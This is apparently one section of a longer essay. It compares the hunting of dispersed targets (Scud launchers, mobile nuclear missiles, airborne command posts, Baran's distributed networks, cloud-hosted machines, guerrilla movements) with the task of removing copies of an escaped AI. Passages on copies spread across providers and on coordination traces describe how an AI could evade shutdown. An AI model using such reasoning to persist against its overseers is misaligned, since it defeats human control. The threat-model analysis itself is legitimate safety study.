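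### The hunt for Scuds in 1991

The best-known hunt for mobile missiles on land went badly. In January 1991, as an American-led coalition began to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Iraq started firing Scuds, inaccurate missiles of Soviet origin, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. American commanders considered the Scuds militarily insignificant and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, did not turn to the mobile launchers until four days into the air campaign. The political danger was much greater, because an Israeli counterattack might have split the coalition.

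Coalition aircraft bombed Iraq's fixed launch sites on the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, but Iraq fired only from mobile launchers, which it had already dispersed. The RAND study *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* describes crews hiding launchers in gullies and under highway bridges, and using convincing decoys. Iraqi crews could set up and fire in under half an hour, compared with up to 90 minutes for Soviet crews with a similar missile. A launcher looked almost the same as any truck to the coalition's radar and infrared sensors.

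Counts of the effort against Iraq's missile forces vary with what they include. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* (2026), by the pseudonymous military writer secretaryrofdefenserock, draws on the US Air Force's official survey of the war and gives roughly 1,500 strikes against those forces, plus another 1,000 patrol sorties meant for mobile launchers that attacked other targets instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives 2,493 sorties, which is close to the sum of those two figures.

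Iraq had around 36 mobile launchers. According to Time, American commanders announced during the war that they had destroyed 16. By the end, aircrews and commandos had reported destroying about 100. Afterwards, the Defense Intelligence Agency could not confirm that American aircraft had destroyed any. Nearly all the reported kills seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles that gave off similar heat.

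Bringing aircraft closer did not solve the problem. Pilots saw signs of a launcher or a launch 42 times, but could hold the target well enough to release a weapon only eight times. Planners had some warning of this from a test before the war, in which aircraft of the types they later used had less than a 50 per cent chance of picking out a launcher even when the aircrew had its exact coordinates.

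The hunt may still have protected some people. Iraq fired 49 missiles in the first ten days and 39 over the remaining month. The Air Force survey attributed the drop to disrupted supply routes and the risk to launch crews. A hunted force can survive and still achieve less, because it spends its time hiding. Iraq's launch rate recovered in the last two weeks, though.

Germany had adapted in much the same way in 1944. After Allied bombers wrecked its large launch sites for V-1 flying bombs in France, it built small, well-camouflaged ones and averaged more than 80 launches a day that summer. Ground forces eventually stopped the attacks by overrunning the sites.

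### Whether the Scud hunt was a fair test

Long and Green give five reasons why the failure in Iraq is weak evidence about nuclear missiles. American intelligence had not spent years mapping where the Scuds operated. Iraqi crews took orders by landline and courier, so there were few radio signals to intercept. Coalition pilots carried conventional bombs, which need an exact position. A Scud weighs less than half as much as a large mobile nuclear missile, such as the Soviet SS-25, and is easier to hide. The Scuds did not threaten American cities, so commanders took fewer risks to find them.

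The argument about weapons is strong, since a rough position that is useless to a pilot with a bomb may be enough for a barrage. The argument about preparation needs some qualification. In December 1990, intelligence officers told American commanders how Iraq dispersed and hid its launchers and roughly how many it had. But they had no reliable list of the hiding places, which is much more useful than knowing an enemy's methods.

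The Soviet SS-25, which entered service in 1985, was a more promising target for radio interception. The missile and its launch vehicle weighed roughly 100 tonnes, so they could use only certain roads. They travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, guards and a field kitchen, and the crews probably talked by radio. Satellites could locate a transmitter to within several kilometres. Over months or years, analysts might also learn which clearing or road junction a code name in the messages referred to.

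The United States set a goal of being able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of Soviet mobile missiles. Even if it had met that goal, a quarter to a half of them could have survived. A 1988 study found ways to retarget ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes. In that time plus a half-hour flight, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could get 28 kilometres from its last known position. If each warhead had a lethal radius of 5 kilometres, an attacker would need more than 30 warheads for each launcher in open country but only about six if the launcher had to stay on one road. That difference could determine whether an attack on dozens of launchers was possible.

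It is unclear how close the Americans came to their goal. An official history of the National Security Agency devotes two pages to mobile missiles, but censors blacked out both pages. Long and Green infer success from broken Soviet codes and reports that the agency had intercepted radio traffic from missile trains. They make a good case that the task was feasible, but the evidence is much weaker than for submarines. The Pentagon also cancelled the stealthy drone that was supposed to follow the missiles continuously.

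### Better sensors since 1991

Later sensors might have made such tracking possible. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is weakening both of the main ways to protect nuclear weapons, because accurate missiles defeat hardening and modern sensors defeat concealment. ("Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities.)

Missiles have become much more accurate. The Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. If two warheads attack each of 200 silos and fail independently, about 166 silos survive at the 1985 rate and about two at today's rate. Countries have also cut their arsenals since the Cold War, which leaves an attacker fewer targets.

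Lieber and Press think that hiding is getting harder. They point to radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and computers that can combine the data and pass it on quickly, though they concede that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge".

Combining sensors helps because searching for rare targets produces many false alarms. Suppose software examines a million vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. It recognises 99 per cent of the launchers and mistakes one ordinary vehicle in a thousand for a launcher. It will flag about 50 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, so only about one alarm in twenty is real. If a second sensor with the same error rates checks every alarm, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about one false alarm remains. Decoys break that assumption, because one with the shape, heat and metal of a launcher can fool several sensors at once.

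Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, agrees that nuclear forces are becoming more vulnerable but thinks Lieber and Press may exaggerate how far this has gone. Secrecy forced them to rely on Cold War data on Soviet submarines, which can't show how vulnerable submarines are now. Their detailed analysis of mobile missiles covered North Korea's roads, and they acknowledged in a footnote that the result does not carry over to countries as big as Russia or China. Ludvik expects great powers to keep their forces survivable if they are willing to pay. Smaller nuclear powers may not be able to, although he notes that no past crisis led a great power to disarm one by force.

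The Chinese analyst Li Bin had earlier doubted that American radar satellites could keep track of China's mobile missiles. Long and Green reply that he left out drones, ground sensors and radio interception. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that all these sensors together would succeed. A drone that can circle over a country with weak air defences might soon be shot down over China or Russia.

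The hiding side can also change its methods. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve together. It lists artificial intelligence, drones and data analysis among the technologies that make older ways of judging such contests inadequate. A better satellite therefore doesn't guarantee that the missiles will be found, since their crews may be using different roads, decoys or radios by the time the satellite is in orbit.

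Mobile launchers had a recent test in 2026, when the United States and Israel spent weeks bombing Iran. In May the Washington Post reported on a confidential CIA assessment that Iran had kept about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers and 70 per cent of its missiles. President Trump had said that 18 or 19 per cent of its missile capability was left. secretaryrofdefenserock, who compares the campaign with the Scud hunt, admits that so many launchers may have survived either because the attackers made little effort to destroy them or because a great effort failed. Iran is also mountainous and far larger than the launch areas in western Iraq, and the United States had too few surveillance drones to watch even a fraction of it continuously.

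The CIA's figure is a leaked estimate from one moment in a war, and nobody can judge how well the attackers' satellites and software worked without knowing how the attackers used them. The figure is still evidence that better sensors have not yet made mobile launchers easy to destroy with conventional weapons. It is much weaker evidence about the kind of war Lieber and Press had in mind, because Iran's missiles were not nuclear and the attackers were not using nuclear barrages.

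### The price of mobility

Trucks, aircraft and ships can't carry heavy protection and still move easily, so once an attacker finds one, a single warhead nearby will usually destroy it.

Mobile forces also need constant upkeep. Submarines return to port for repairs and new crews, and an enemy can wait for them there. Britain has four missile submarines so that it can keep at least one at sea. On land, every vehicle that supports a launcher is another object that satellites can detect.

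Forces that stay at base until a crisis depend on warning. The Department of Defense said in 1980 that a false alarm could scatter them and perhaps expose them to attack, while a missed alarm would leave them "sitting ducks" for a small number of warheads. Even a correct decision to disperse carries a risk. OTA warned that the Soviet Union might mistake the takeoff of missile-carrying aircraft for preparations for an American first strike.

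Communication is usually harder too, though how much harder depends on the system. OTA thought communications with small submarines would be different from those on land, but not necessarily worse. However, limits on communication meant that the Air Force's silos got rapid retargeting in the 1990s and the Navy's submarines got it only later. A mobile launcher also has to know exactly where it is to aim, and if it relies on navigation satellites, an enemy may attack those first.

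Radio silence makes a launcher harder to find but also harder to command. Iraq accepted slow orders by courier because its Scuds did not have to fire at short notice. A nuclear power could instead give launch authority to local commanders in advance, but Long and Green note that even countries under severe threat have been reluctant to do so. AI copies that had to coordinate would face a similar problem, since every message between them would give investigators something to trace.

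## Airborne command posts and distributed communication networks

A missile that survives an attack is no use if nobody can order it to launch. American planners therefore had to protect commanders and their communications as well as weapons. An AI resembles a command post more than a missile. A command post takes in information and sends out decisions, and a second post with the same codes, plans and radios can do the same job.

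### Bunkers and the aircraft that mirrored them

*Command, Control, and Communications (C3)*, a chapter of OTA's 1981 report on the MX, listed four fixed centres that supported American nuclear commanders. They were in the Pentagon, at a rural site outside Washington, at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and under the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. OTA warned that the Soviet Union could destroy such centres early in a war, a weakness they shared with silos.

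From 3 February 1961 to 24 July 1990, Strategic Air Command kept a converted Boeing jet in the air over the central United States at all times, with a general and a staff on board. *The Airborne Command Post System* (Boensch, 2024) explains that the aircraft's call sign, Looking Glass, came from its mission of mirroring the underground command post. U.S. Strategic Command's *E-6B Airborne Command Post (ABNCP)* reports that the flights totaled more than 281,000 hours without an accident.

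By the mid-1960s Soviet missiles also threatened the buried control centres from which crews launched the Minuteman missiles. SAC responded by giving its command aircraft a radio link that could launch the missiles directly, and tested it successfully in April 1967. The airborne crew could use the link only if the crews on the ground were dead or had given it access. Other aircraft waited on runways, ready to form a chain of radio relays from Washington to the missile fields. According to Boensch, these relay aircraft had priority for take-off over aircraft carrying nuclear weapons.

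The president had a separate aircraft, the E-4B, a modified Boeing 747 that can carry up to 112 people. OTA assumed that in a war all orders to the MX force would start from or pass through this aircraft. Air Force Global Strike Command's *E-4B* (2025) lists four aircraft in the current fleet, with at least one always on alert. Like the proposed missile-carrying aircraft, the E-4B needs warning of an attack to take off in time.

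Submarines needed a different link, because seawater absorbs all but the lowest radio frequencies. Transmitters at those frequencies need enormous antennas, which are easy targets on land. The US Navy therefore used TACAMO ("Take Charge and Move Out"), an aircraft that trailed its antenna behind it. Bisher, who worked on the system as an engineer in the early 1980s, describes two wires, one five miles long and the other two miles long. The pilot flew in a tight circle close to stalling speed to make the antenna hang vertically, as it had to for transmission. A flight lasted about ten and a half hours. Crews often landed at a different airfield from where they took off, and they flew random patterns to mislead observers.

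The Naval Air Development Center's *TACAMO Strategic Communications System Development at the NAVAIRDEVCEN* (1984) recounts that the Navy meant TACAMO aircraft to fill in from 1962 only until Sanguine, a survivable transmitter on land, was ready. By 1975, Soviet missiles had become more accurate and carried several warheads each, so Sanguine no longer looked survivable and the Navy kept the aircraft. Bisher writes that one was always over the Atlantic and another over the Pacific until the end of the Cold War. That probably overstates the airborne coverage of the Pacific, which the Navy's review still described as an expansion of the mission in 1984.

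### What the aircraft depended on

Command aircraft, like missile-carrying aircraft, could stay in the air for only a limited time. The E-4B can fly for 12 hours on its own fuel, and OTA expected the aircraft that controlled the missiles to last about 14. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center* gives the E-4B's endurance as 72 hours with aerial refuelling, but the tankers need surviving airfields and fuel. Even after landing, one aircraft would have had to be within 50 to 100 miles of the planned MX shelters to receive their reports, and OTA doubted that the Soviet Union would leave every airfield that close intact.

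They also depended on radio. Command aircraft could communicate directly with each other only within 300 to 450 miles, so they needed a chain of aircraft to reach farther. A nuclear explosion high above the country could black out shortwave radio for hours, and its electromagnetic pulse could wreck unprotected electronics across most of the continent. OTA thought no single link could be made completely safe. It recommended several links that would fail for different reasons, so that one kind of attack could not cut them all.

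Short messages made this easier. Even a very slow link can carry a launch order for a prepared plan, which might need only 20 bits, enough to distinguish more than a million orders. Sending missiles new targets took far more data, and commanders also wanted a reply confirming that the targets had arrived. A command system that only had to send launch orders could therefore work with much poorer links than one that had to manage a changing war.

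One part of the MX plan worked without a commander. Planners would number the missiles from 1 to 200 and rank their sets of targets in the same order. After an attack, each surviving missile would report by radio, and every surviving shelter that received a report would repeat it. If missile 1 did not report, missile 200 would take over its targets. If missile 2 was also missing, missile 199 would take over missile 2's targets. The force could lose any of its missiles and still cover the most important targets, as long as the survivors could receive each other's reports. Only shelters with missiles would start a report, so an enemy able to locate the signals could have found the missiles, though OTA thought the signals were too short-ranged for that.

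### Baran's distributed network

Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, had studied how to keep survivors in contact on a much larger scale. In *On Distributed Communications*, a memorandum for the Air Force, Baran (1964) distinguished three kinds of network. In a centralised network, every station connects to one central switch, and destroying that switch cuts off every station. A decentralised network joins several such networks together, so an attacker has to destroy a handful of switches instead of one. A distributed network has no central switches. Each station connects to its neighbours, as in a fishing net, and passes on messages for all the others.

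Baran tested the distributed design by simulating an 18-by-18 grid of 324 stations on a computer. The program destroyed each station with a fixed probability, then found the largest group of survivors that could still reach each other. The test was demanding because Baran counted intact stations as lost if they were cut off from this group.

He repeated this for networks with different numbers of links. A network needs at least about one link per station to hold together, which he called redundancy level one. Level three has three times as many links, so a station in the middle of the grid has six neighbours.

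Networks with close to the minimum number of links broke up under light attacks. At a redundancy level of three or four, almost every station that survived the attack was still in contact with the rest, and adding more links helped little. Baran (1965) said in *A Briefing on the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network* that such networks could maintain good communications "even where perhaps half of the stations are destroyed". But each network held together only up to a certain level of attack and then deteriorated rapidly.

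Aiming at particular links did not help the attacker much. Baran considered an attempt to cut a network in two by destroying the 32 links across the middle. If each weapon had a 50 per cent chance of destroying its link, the attacker would need 288 weapons, or nine per link, for a better than 90 per cent chance of cutting all 32. Even then, almost half of the original stations could remain connected on one side. The attacker would also have to know every link, because a single missed link could keep the two halves connected.

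The result depended on stations being able to choose a new route after the damage. Baran compared this with fixing three separate routes in advance between each pair of stations. The fixed routes did much worse because stations could not try the many other paths that might remain. If every station has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and each route passes through five others, one route works with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, and at least one of the three works about 70 per cent of the time. With ten stations on each route, the chance that at least one works falls to 29 per cent.

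Baran proposed cutting messages into blocks of 1,024 bits, each carrying its own address. Each station would record how far passing blocks had travelled and use this to work out the quickest route to each destination, so no station would have to hold a master plan that an attacker could destroy. If the best link was busy or destroyed, the station would immediately try the next best. In one simulation, 49 stations that started with no information about the network found efficient routes to each other within a second.

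The Air Force never built Baran's network, but the internet sends data in addressed blocks, as his design did. The researchers who built ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, mainly wanted to share time on expensive computers. CircleID's *The Fragile Network* points out that the military did not design the internet to survive a nuclear war, contrary to the popular story.

Baran (1962) stated in *On Distributed Communications Networks* that extra parts bring an "exponential payoff for a linear increase of added elements" only if they fail more or less independently. His stations were far enough apart that one weapon would seldom destroy two, but his simulations did not include a common-cause failure, such as a fault in the software that ran all the stations.

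### What happens when a network has hubs

In many real networks, most nodes have a few links and a few nodes have a great many, as with airports and their routes. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) studied how such networks respond to damage in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*.

In a network of 100 computers, four might be hubs, each connected to 24 ordinary computers and to the other three hubs. If four of the 100 fail at random, there is an 85 per cent chance that all four are ordinary, in which case the other 96 stay connected. If an attacker disables the four hubs instead, the 96 ordinary computers still work, but no two of them can communicate.

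In a ten-by-ten grid of computers, each linked to those beside, above and below it, an attacker who removes four computers can cut off at most six others, all in one corner. The remaining 90 stay connected. But the grid needs 180 links, compared with 102 for the network with hubs, which is one reason hubs are so common.

Albert and colleagues found the same contrast in a model network of 10,000 nodes. When 5 per cent of the nodes failed at random, the average number of steps between the remaining nodes did not change. When the researchers instead removed the 5 per cent with the most links, the average doubled. They also tested a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, each representing a separately run network, such as a telephone company's. Removing 2.5 per cent of these nodes at random had no effect on the average number of steps, but removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled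 it. Removing about 3 per cent this way, or fewer than 200 networks, broke the map into fragments.

Internet engineers objected that the hub model fit maps of the internet better than the internet itself. According to *Another view of the Internet's fragility* (2005), a news report, John Doyle's group at the California Institute of Technology found that the physical network of routers (the machines that direct traffic) lacks most of the features the model predicts. A router can handle only so much traffic, so engineers can give it many slow links or a few fast ones. The routers with the most links therefore tend to serve local customers near the network's edge, and losing one does limited harm to everyone else. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, warned that different ways of modelling the internet had led to opposite conclusions about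 it.

Another objection is that removing a node from the map may not correspond to any possible physical attack. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* (2005) gives the example of Sprintlink, a large American network that appears as a single point on these maps of business relationships. Its equipment is spread across a continent, so no physical attack could simply switch it off. The analysis being criticized also left out how networks reroute traffic when a connection fails.

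These objections are convincing for bombs and broken cables, so the 3 per cent figure is a poor guide to how much physical damage the internet could take. They are weaker for a software fault or an order from management, because either can affect everything a company runs, wherever the equipment is.

### Many machines, few providers

Commercial computing has become much more concentrated since these studies. Businesses now rent a large share of their computing power from cloud providers, which own the data centres and let customers start and stop machines remotely. By industry estimates, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 60 per cent of this market worldwide in 2025.

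On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's northern Virginia data centres disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, the game Fortnite, British banks and the British tax authority's website. Many of these organisations had no obvious connection with each other or with Virginia, but they depended, directly or through a supplier, on services Amazon ran there.

Amazon traced the outage, in which no machines were physically destroyed, to the automatic system that keeps an up-to-date list of network addresses for one of its databases. Part of the cause was the redundancy Amazon had added for safety, which consisted of three independent copies of the program that applied changes to the list. One copy fell behind and overwrote a new version of the list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old version as out of date, which left the database with no addresses, so other programs could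 not find it. Engineers fixed this in about three hours, but the failures it had caused elsewhere lasted until the afternoon, about fifteen hours after the outage began.

A system spread over thousands of rented machines can therefore be much less dispersed than it looks. In the opening section's example, there was a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one of fifty independent copies of an AI would survive. Suppose instead that the fifty copies run on machines belonging to three providers, and that hunters have a 90 per cent chance of getting each provider to remove every copy it hosts. The chance that at least one copy survives is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The AI is effectively in only three places, and hunters can reach it through the providers without shutting down the internet.

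The outage is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Amazon reported that virtual machines already running in Virginia stayed healthy, while customers had trouble starting new ones. An AI running there might have lost contact with other services and been unable to expand, but its existing copies would probably have kept running. The outage was also an accident, not a search for particular machines. A provider can delete any machine it hosts, but to remove an AI it first has to tell the AI's machines from those of millions of legitimate customers.

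Computers in homes and offices have no hosting company that can switch them off, but they can share other weaknesses. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and thousands of other organisations around the world, and many needed manual repair.

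## Fortified strongholds and dispersed fighters in guerrilla wars

Guerrilla movements hunted by a much stronger army have often had to choose between holding ground and scattering, and several tried both at different times. Their strategies were tested in combat, unlike fields of nuclear missile silos, which nobody has ever attacked.

### Mao's three phases

Mao Zedong, who led the Chinese communists to power in 1949, treated the choice between dispersing and holding ground as a question of timing. In 1937 and 1938 he described how a weak movement could defeat a strong army in a long war with three phases. In the first phase, the guerrillas fight in small, scattered groups. They attack isolated units, avoid battles they might lose, and win over the people who feed and hide them. In the second phase, neither side can defeat the other, and the guerrillas expand the areas they control. They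 don't gather into a regular army that can take cities and hold a front line until the third phase. After a serious defeat, they can return to an earlier phase.

Even in the first phase, Mao wanted base areas, where fighters could train, rest and recruit. Connable and Libicki (2010), in the RAND study *How Insurgencies End*, quote his warning that guerrillas cannot last long without them. A base area is a form of sanctuary, meaning territory where a border, a government or the difficulty of an attack protects a hunted group. An article in Small Wars Journal distinguishes active outside support, such as a state deliberately providing shelter, supplies or money, from passive support, in which a neighbouring state cannot keep the guerrillas out.

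Other revolutionaries trusted bases much less. Ernesto "Che" Guevara, the Argentine who fought beside Fidel Castro in Cuba, accepted that a young movement needed some inaccessible refuge but thought fixed bases led to stagnation. He imagined a band that marched by day and camped somewhere new each night. Carlos Marighella, a Brazilian who wrote a manual for urban guerrillas, wanted small, deliberately separate groups with no rear area. Connable and Libicki conclude that Guevara's theory worked only in Cuba and that the lack of a sanctuary crippled nearly every urban movement.

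### The Red Army in Jiangxi and on the Long March

In the early 1930s the Chinese communists governed a rural base area in Jiangxi province, in the south-east. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government launched five campaigns against it. The Red Army defeated the first four largely by letting the Nationalist columns advance until they were far apart, then concentrating its forces against one of them.

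For the fifth campaign, which began in autumn 1933, Chiang stopped offering such targets. His troops, estimated at half a million to a million men, advanced a few kilometres at a time, built thousands of small forts connected by roads, and cut off the base's trade, including its salt. By then other party leaders had pushed Mao aside. They followed the advice of Otto Braun, a German sent by the Communist International, and ordered about 100,000 regular soldiers to defend the edges of the base. The Red Army suffered more than 5,000 casualties in under three weeks defending the town of Guangchang in April 1934, and lost it anyway.

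In October 1934 about 86,000 people broke out to the west on what became known as the Long March. Battle, hunger and desertion had reduced the column to fewer than 8,000 by the time it reached northern Shaanxi a year later, a poor and remote region where local communists already had a small base. The soldiers who stayed behind in the south scattered into the hills. Three years later the survivors from there and neighbouring provinces numbered only about 10,000.

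Scattering therefore saved the movement after fixed defence had failed, but it led to terrible losses and did not bring victory. The communists' position changed when Japan's full invasion of China in 1937 forced Chiang to stop hunting them and left large areas behind Japanese lines where they could organise. By 1945 the party claimed more than 900,000 regular troops. It won the civil war four years later with large conventional armies, after Soviet forces in Manchuria had let it take over captured Japanese weapons.

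### Grammos and Vitsi

The Greek communists switched from dispersal to holding ground. Their Democratic Army began as a guerrilla force after the Second World War, with shelter and supplies from Yugoslavia and Albania. In late 1947 its leaders decided to fight as conventional light infantry and hold positions in the mountains along the northern border.

The Greek army attacked the main stronghold, on Mount Grammos, in June 1948. Tens of thousands of soldiers needed about ten weeks to take it from roughly 10,000 guerrillas, most of whom then escaped. According to Connable and Libicki, guerrillas driven out of a position that year slipped over the border, reorganised and came back to a new one.

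In August 1949 the army attacked again. The stronghold at Vitsi fell in about a week and Grammos in about five days. The remaining guerrillas retreated into Albania, and the war was over by October.

The guerrillas were in a weaker position by the second summer. In July 1949 the Yugoslav leader, Josip Broz Tito, closed the border because the Greek communists had sided with Moscow in his quarrel with the Soviet Union. Most of the guerrillas' supplies had come through Yugoslavia, and Albania could not replace them. The Greek army had a new commander and American equipment, and it had grown from about 90,000 men in 1946 to nearly 200,000, compared with about 20,000 guerrillas.

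Connable and Libicki do not say which change mattered most. The government army was already winning battles in the spring, before Tito closed the border, so it might have taken the mountains in any case. But losing Grammos in 1948 had not destroyed the Democratic Army. While the border was open, the guerrillas could lose a stronghold and keep most of their fighters.

### The Tamil Tigers

For a quarter of a century, the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, who wanted a separate state for Sri Lanka's Tamil minority, alternated between holding strongholds and dispersing. When Indian troops took their stronghold, the city of Jaffna, in 1987, the Tigers moved into the jungle and fought as guerrillas until India withdrew in 1990. They recaptured Jaffna, lost it to the Sri Lankan army in 1995, and again retreated to the jungle. By 2000 they were strong enough to overrun a large army base at Elephant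 Pass, which controls the road to Jaffna.

A ceasefire in 2002 left the Tigers in control of much of the north. They ran courts, police and a tax system, and had artillery, a small navy and a few light aircraft. In Mao's terms, they had reached the third phase. Connable and Libicki describe the Tigers as close to what the group might have regarded as victory, but the Tigers kept attacking.

When full-scale war returned in 2006, the Tamil Tigers were weaker than they looked. Their eastern commander had defected in 2004, taking thousands of fighters with him. India, whose Tamil south had once sheltered the Tigers, had turned against them after they assassinated its former prime minister Rajiv Gandhi in 1991. The Sri Lankan navy sank most of the ships that brought their weapons. The army grew to about 200,000 soldiers, while most estimates put the Tigers at between 10,000 and 30,000.

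The army took the east in 2007, then squeezed the Tigers into a shrinking area in the north. In May 2009 it trapped the last of them on a strip of beach, where their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, died. The Tigers had forced hundreds of thousands of civilians to retreat with them, and the army shelled areas where those civilians were sheltering. A United Nations panel later found that an estimate of as many as 40,000 civilian deaths in the last months was credible.

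This time the Tigers had the sea behind them and no friendly country across it. They also had more to lose by scattering than in 1995, because they could not hide artillery, courts and ships in the jungle. No new war followed their defeat, although Connable and Libicki had expected, as the war ended, years of negotiations and at least one splinter group that might restart the fighting. The government had killed or captured nearly the whole organisation in one place, and it detained and screened the people who came out.

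### Islamic State before and after Mosul

Al-Qaeda in Iraq, the group that became Islamic State, has survived two rounds of dispersal. It used the city of Fallujah as a base for much of 2004, until American troops retook the city that November. The group then operated from remote desert and farmland in Anbar province and brought in fighters and supplies through Syria. In 2006 and 2007 local tribes turned against it while more American and Iraqi troops moved into small outposts among the population, and within about a year it had lost Anbar.

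Connable and Libicki think the loss of these refuges inside Iraq mattered more than anything that happened in Syria. The group needed little from abroad, because old Iraqi army munitions lay all over the countryside and many of its members were former soldiers. Many who fled Anbar settled in and around Mosul, in the north. In 2010 the American commander in Iraq announced that his forces had killed or captured 34 of the group's 42 top leaders.

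The remnant recovered when its enemies turned their attention elsewhere. American troops left in 2011, and the civil war in Syria gave the group ungoverned territory next door. In June 2014 it took Mosul, a city of more than a million people, and declared a caliphate. At its height it ruled perhaps ten million people in Iraq and Syria, and it raised far more money from taxes and oil than a hidden network could have.

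Holding cities gave the Islamic State's enemies something to besiege. In October 2016 about 100,000 Iraqi and Kurdish troops, with American air support, began attacking Mosul. An estimated 3,000 to 5,000 fighters held out for nine months, using tunnels, snipers and hundreds of car bombs. More than 1,000 Iraqi soldiers and thousands of civilians died. Raqqa, the group's main city in Syria, fell in October 2017 after more than four months, and its last village fell in March 2019. No neighbouring state would protect the group, so its strongholds could only delay defeat.

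Fighters who had left the cities returned to small cells in deserts and mountains. In 2018 United Nations monitors estimated that the group still had 20,000 to 30,000 members in Iraq and Syria. By 2025 they estimated that it had about 3,000 fighters there, who could still carry out bombings and ambushes but could not govern a town. By then its branches in Africa had become more active than the original organisation. The group has survived for years without its cities, but with much less power than it had when it held them.

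### Algiers, Bolivia and Peru

Scattered groups also fail, and some have failed faster than the strongholds did.

In 1957 the National Liberation Front (FLN), which was fighting to end French rule in Algeria, had perhaps 1,500 activists in Algiers. Its bombers and gunmen worked in cells, and a member was supposed to know only the person who had recruited him and the two people he had recruited. In January the French government gave General Jacques Massu and several thousand paratroopers control of the city. They sealed off the old Muslim quarter, made residents of each block answerable for their neighbours, and arrested huge numbers of suspects. Interrogators systematically tortured suspects, and officers used the answers to fill in a chart of the organisation. By October the French had captured the FLN's leader in the city, Yacef Saadi, and killed his deputy.

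A simple calculation shows why the cells slowed the French but did not stop them. Suppose each prisoner knows two members whom the police have not yet found, and the police have a 40 per cent chance of catching each one before he escapes. Each arrest then leads to 0.8 more on average, and the chain ends after about five arrests. If quicker interrogation raises the chance to 60 per cent, each arrest leads to 1.2 more, and the chain can run through most of the network. Limiting what each member knows therefore protects the others only if they can react faster than their pursuers.

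The FLN lost Algiers, but its army in Tunisia and Morocco survived because French troops could not destroy it without attacking another country. French fortifications on the borders kept most of that army out of Algeria. French torture helped turn opinion against the war in France and abroad. Algeria became independent in 1962, and Connable and Libicki list the war among those in which a government suppressed the fighters and still lost.

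Guevara had no such reserve in Bolivia. He arrived in late 1966 planning to start a revolution that would spread across South America, but his force never exceeded about 50 people. The Bolivian Communist Party refused to support him. His men had studied Quechua, but people in the area mostly spoke Guaraní or Spanish. No local peasant joined, and some told the army where the guerrillas were. In April 1967 the band split into two groups, which searched for each other for months without success. The army destroyed one group in August. In October a Bolivian battalion trained by American special forces captured Guevara, who was with the other group, and shot him the next day.

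His band was mobile and hard to find in rough country, as his theory required. But it had only the supplies it carried or bought, and any farmer it approached for food could report it. Castro had started with even fewer men after landing in Cuba in 1956, but a growing network in the towns sent him recruits and weapons, and the government he faced was losing its army's loyalty.

Peru's Shining Path was much larger and lasted longer. The Maoist movement began its war in 1980 and by the early 1990s had thousands of fighters in scattered columns and urban cells. Its founder, Abimael Guzmán, made the main decisions, and his followers treated his thought as infallible. A small police unit in Lima traced him by watching suspected safe houses and searching their rubbish. In September 1992 it arrested him and several other leaders above a dance studio and seized records of the organisation. A year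 later he called for peace talks from prison. The movement split, and the violence fell sharply.

Shining Path's columns were far apart but all depended on Guzmán, so his capture was a common-cause failure. The group also declined because it had killed thousands of the peasants it claimed to represent, and many villages had armed themselves against it. A remnant survived in remote coca-growing valleys, and Connable and Libicki describe the insurgency as reigniting less than a decade later, but it has never again threatened to overthrow the government.

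Removing a leader does seem to help governments more generally. By Connable and Libicki's count, governments won eight of the 11 decided wars in which they killed or captured a dominant military leader, and six of the 21 in which such a leader remained free. Some of that difference must arise because a government that is already winning has a better chance of catching the leader.

### Evidence from larger samples

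A handful of famous wars can support almost any theory, so researchers have also compared large numbers of them. Connable and Libicki began with an existing list of 127 civil wars. They dropped those that looked more like coups or brief uprisings, added some recent ones, and ended up with 89. RAND analysts then classified each war by its outcome and by features such as sanctuary, state support and the guerrillas' organisation. The results for sanctuary were:

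| Sanctuary outside the country or region | Government won | Mixed result | Insurgents won | Still going on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 13 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| A neighbour could not keep them out | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A neighbour let them stay | 12 | 10 | 20 | 4 |

Leaving aside unfinished wars and those with mixed outcomes, insurgents won 20 of 32 wars when a neighbouring country willingly let them stay and three of 16 when they had no sanctuary. They won three of six when the neighbour merely failed to keep them out, but six wars are too few to conclude much. Connable and Libicki suggest that sanctuary may matter partly because a willing host usually provides other help.

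State support showed a similar pattern. Insurgents with a state sponsor won about twice as often as they lost, but those whose sponsor withdrew completely lost four times as often as they won.

Insurgents who held territory won about as often as those who did not. Those who had held some at any point before the end won 22 and lost 23 of the decided wars, while those who never held any won four and lost five. This is a weak test of strongholds, because 74 of the 89 movements held territory at some time and it is unclear from the figures whether they defended it to the end or abandoned it. Still, the result suggests that holding territory is much less valuable to insurgents than having access to a neighbouring country's territory.

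The median war in the study lasted ten years, and the government's chances, if anything, improved slightly with time. This counts against the idea that guerrillas win by outlasting the government. Guerrilla groups with a unified hierarchy did better than loose networks, even though the police can catch a hierarchy's leader.

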